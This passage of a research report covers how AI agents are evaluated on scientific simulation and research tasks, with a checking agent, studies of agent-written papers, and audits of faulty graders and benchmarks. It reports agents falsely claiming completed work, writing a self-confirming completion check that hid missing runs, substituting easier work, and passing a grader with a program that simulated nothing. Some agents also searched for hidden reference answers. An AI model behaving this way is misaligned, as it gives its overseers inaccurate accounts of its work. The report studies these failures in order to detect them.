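
The team first tested a base agent, the language model DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash in a simple loop that runs commands and reads their output. The structural part of the score is worth at most 60 points. The agent scored exactly 60 on 22 of the 30 tasks, higher on six and lower on two. Only the six higher scores must include some numerical credit. The files looked complete, but in most tasks the scorer couldn't reproduce the results from them.

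The team then built WindPilot, which runs the same model and checks its work along the way. WindPilot records every command with a hash, a short code calculated from a file's contents that changes if the file does. Fixed code checks that the settings in each case match the contract and that the reported arrays match the raw output. If those checks pass, a language model reviews whether the evidence supports the conclusions, at most twice per task.

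| | Base agent | WindPilot |
|---|---|---|
| Mean score | 62.5 | 72.5 |
| Tasks above 60 | 6 | 17 |
| Tasks at 80 or more | 3 | 10 |
| Tasks at 100 | 0 | 3 |
| Mean number of steps | 130 | 105 |

The 95% interval for the 10-point gain runs from 3.6 to 16.7. Clearer instructions don't seem to explain the gain, because an intermediate version that added the contract to the prompt and isolated each run scored 62.3, no better than the base agent. The score rose to 70.5 after the team added checks, reviews and limits on running time. Each version ran only once per task, and each step added several features at once.

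Most of the gain came from 13 tasks on setting up the incoming wind and boundary conditions, where the mean rose from 56.5 to 75.0. In the 16 tasks that simulated flow around buildings, it rose only from 67.4 to 68.6.

### What WindPilot repaired

One task required converting wind data between compass directions and the solver's coordinates. The raw output had three velocity components at 52 points and 20 times. The agent's file kept the points and components but lost the time dimension, so nobody could have matched its numbers to the raw samples. WindPilot's check reported the mismatch, and the agent exported the data again. The final score was 90, compared with 30 for the base agent.

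In another task, the agent simulated flow over heated ground in three cases. The automatic checks passed, but the reviewing model noticed that the heat flow at the ground didn't match the contract. The agent corrected the heat flow and reran all three cases. A second review found that the saved scripts couldn't reproduce the reported numbers, and the agent fixed that too. The score rose from 60 to 85.

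The 85 points consist of 60 for structure and 25 for raw data, arrays and recomputation. The missing 15 are apparently for agreement with the reference, which the reported result still didn't match, even though anyone could now recompute it.

Qu and colleagues call a result usable if an independent scorer can recompute it from the raw output, and they treat a positive numerical score as the sign of this. This standard is modest, since 8 of the 40 numerical points in the roughness task are for the format of the result and for meeting the run's thresholds. WindPilot's mean of 72.5 implies that it earned only about a third of the numerical points.

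Most of the errors the fixed checks found were poor record-keeping. Of 101 distinct errors, 62 were missing or unreadable files and 15 were mismatches with raw data. By each task's last check, 97 of the 101 no longer appeared. The reviewing model, however, approved only 9 of the 57 submissions it received, so at least 21 of the 30 tasks ended without its approval.

The same team wrote the benchmark and the agent, and WindPilot checks file formats, hashes and array sizes that also affect the score. On the earlier scale of independence, this is a test by developers with a separate reference. This overlap is less of a concern for the base agent's result, because the team had no obvious reason to tune that agent.

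### Tracing claims to the logs

*Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined whole research papers written by agents, including their code and logs. Ten scientists, nearly all current or former staff of US national laboratories, proposed 15 follow-ups to their own published or forthcoming work. The topics include plasma physics, models of forces between atoms, and quantum computing. All the studies are computational, but not all are simulations of the kind this report covers.

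No reference answers exist, because nobody has done these studies. Instead, the scientists listed the conditions that a good paper would have to meet, and the team turned them into detailed questions of three kinds:

- Integrity: do the claims and numbers match the code and logs?
- Completeness: are all the required files and records there?
- Sufficiency: does the work reach the scientist's standard?

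The agents knew the conditions in advance and had no time limit. If an agent stopped early, the team could restart it, for up to five rounds of work.

Nine agents wrote 135 papers. None met every condition, and 114 failed the integrity check. The most common problems were mismatches between the paper and its code (90 papers), numbers that contradicted the recorded evidence (85) and false claims of completed work (68). The 21 papers that passed the integrity check came from GPT-6 Astra (11 of its 15), GPT-5.6 Sol (six) and Claude Opus 5.5 (four).

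A paper fails the check if it fails a single question, so the problems in the 114 failed papers range from small mismatches to invented work. Astra passed 98% of the individual integrity questions but failed the check on four papers. Only two papers presented numbers typed into the code as computed results.

The team also read the working records of 64 agent runs. In 58 of them, the agent had been too lenient in checking its own work. One agent, using Claude Fable 5, planned to test four families of mathematical functions at two settings, but the script that launched the runs included them at only one. The agent then wrote a completion check that took its list of expected runs from the same script, so the check reported 41 of 41 runs complete while four planned runs were missing. The agent relied on this check in later reviews. Comparing the list of runs with the original plan would have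 revealed the missing runs.

In 34 of the 64 runs, the agent recognised it had missed a requirement but reported the shortfall instead of fixing it. In 21 runs, it replaced required work with something smaller or easier. Within each agent's papers, running time had almost no relation to the share of conditions met.

### How reliable the grading was

A language model, GPT-6 Astra, graded the papers, including its own, which received the best scores. The team tested its reliability in two ways.

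First, the scientists read three anonymous papers on each topic and wrote down their criticisms. The table shows how many of these criticisms the grading questions covered and, for those, how often the model agreed with the scientist.

| The scientists' judgments | Number | Covered | Model agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the paper met the research goal | 41 | 100% | 100% |
| Major weaknesses | 133 | 94% | 83% |
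| Quality and impact | 73 | 75% | 64% |

This comparison mostly tests whether the model detects faults that experts notice. A grader that flagged everything as a fault would also match a list of criticisms, so the comparison provides little evidence about false alarms. The scientists judged the papers, whereas the integrity check depends on code and logs. The figure of 114 therefore has less human confirmation than the finding that no paper met its scientist's standard.

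Second, the team had the model grade 52 papers four times each. It gave the same integrity verdict all four times for 86.5% of the papers, compared with 69% for Claude Opus 5.5. The main results use the majority verdict from four gradings and count ties as failures. Majority voting reduces the effect of inconsistent verdicts but can't correct an error that the model makes every time.

### When the test is wrong

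A low score can also come from mistakes in the benchmark. A team led by researchers at Yale University re-graded six physics benchmarks in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026). Physicists reviewed 250 answers that the benchmarks had marked wrong and found only 12 real physics errors, according to The News International's *Is AI ready to rewrite our understanding of physics?* (2026). The rest involved faults such as wrong reference answers, ambiguous questions and graders that rejected correct work.

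CritPt, one of the six, consists of research-level problems. Experts had spent an average of more than 40 hours reviewing each one, according to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. The re-grading team still found errors in 21 of the 56 problems it examined. It repaired 19, dropped two and worked out its own reference solutions for the remaining 54.

GPT-5.6 Sol scored 32% on the original benchmark, and The News International reports that a leading model scored 94.4% on the corrected set. The two scores aren't comparable, because the first is an average over five attempts at 70 problems, while the second uses a smaller set and counts a problem as solved if any of four attempts succeeds. But the audit found only five model errors on CritPt, so faulty problems clearly accounted for much of the low original score.

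These were questions with definite answers, not simulations, so the share of errors may differ in FoamBench or ExtFoamBench. Still, the result suggests checking the references before blaming the agents for a score near zero.

Liu, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines*, looked for such faults in their own benchmark. Agents had to restore old scientific software or write engineering programs from a specification, and hidden programs graded the results. The team logged 28 defects in these graders, of which 24 made them reject correct work and two made them accept incorrect work. In all but one case, the team had first blamed the model. The imbalance may arise partly because people look more closely at a surprising failure than at a pass.

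One of the two lenient defects was in the fluid-flow task. A 134-line program passed every test without simulating anything. It had no mesh and calculated its answers from exact formulas in the specification. The task also required the divergence, which measures whether the flow conserves mass. The program reported zero, and the grader accepted that value instead of computing the divergence from the velocity field. The three strongest models had written real solvers, but their passing scores couldn't prove it, and the team withdrew an earlier claim that the scores did.

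Liu and colleagues recommend three checks on a grader:

- Solve each task by the method in the specification and see whether the result can meet the threshold. This revealed four tolerances that the prescribed methods couldn't reach.
- Investigate when several separately written programs agree with each other but not with the reference. Three models produced identical currency figures, and the reference turned out to include a factor that the specification never mentioned.
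- Recompute any diagnostic from the submitted files instead of accepting the reported value.

The second check can only raise a suspicion, because separately written programs often share mistakes. In another of the team's cases, four programs agreed on an area that differed from the reference, and the reference was right.

### References within reach

A hidden reference is useful only if the agent can't access it or something very similar. Some agents in the finite-element study searched for the reference programs, and FoamBench has a milder form of the problem. *A Preliminary Assessment of Coding Agents for CFD Workflows* classes nine of the benchmark's 16 advanced tasks as close variants of tutorials that come with OpenFOAM, although FoamBench's designers describe the advanced tasks as unlike those tutorials.

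In that study, an agent with its standard instructions finished four of the nine. When the researchers told it to find the nearest tutorial, copy it and change as little as possible, it finished all nine. Seven had an error below 0.1, roughly the limit for success in *CFDLLMBench*. This is a legitimate method that engineers also use, but the score then measures how well an agent finds and edits an existing case, a skill that may not carry over to a problem without a similar tutorial. In a different task, which called for an off-centre cylinder, the agent copied a tutorial's mesh and left the cylinder where the tutorial had it.

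A model may also have seen the reference during training. Liu and colleagues deleted the main part of a published program and asked models to rebuild it. One rebuilt program matched the original down to its internal variable names and printed messages, which suggests that the model remembered the code. The team then renamed everything in the program and removed references to the paper that described it. The rebuilt programs looked much less like the original, but no model passed less often. Each model had only one to three attempts at each version of the task, so the test could have missed a moderate drop in pass rates.
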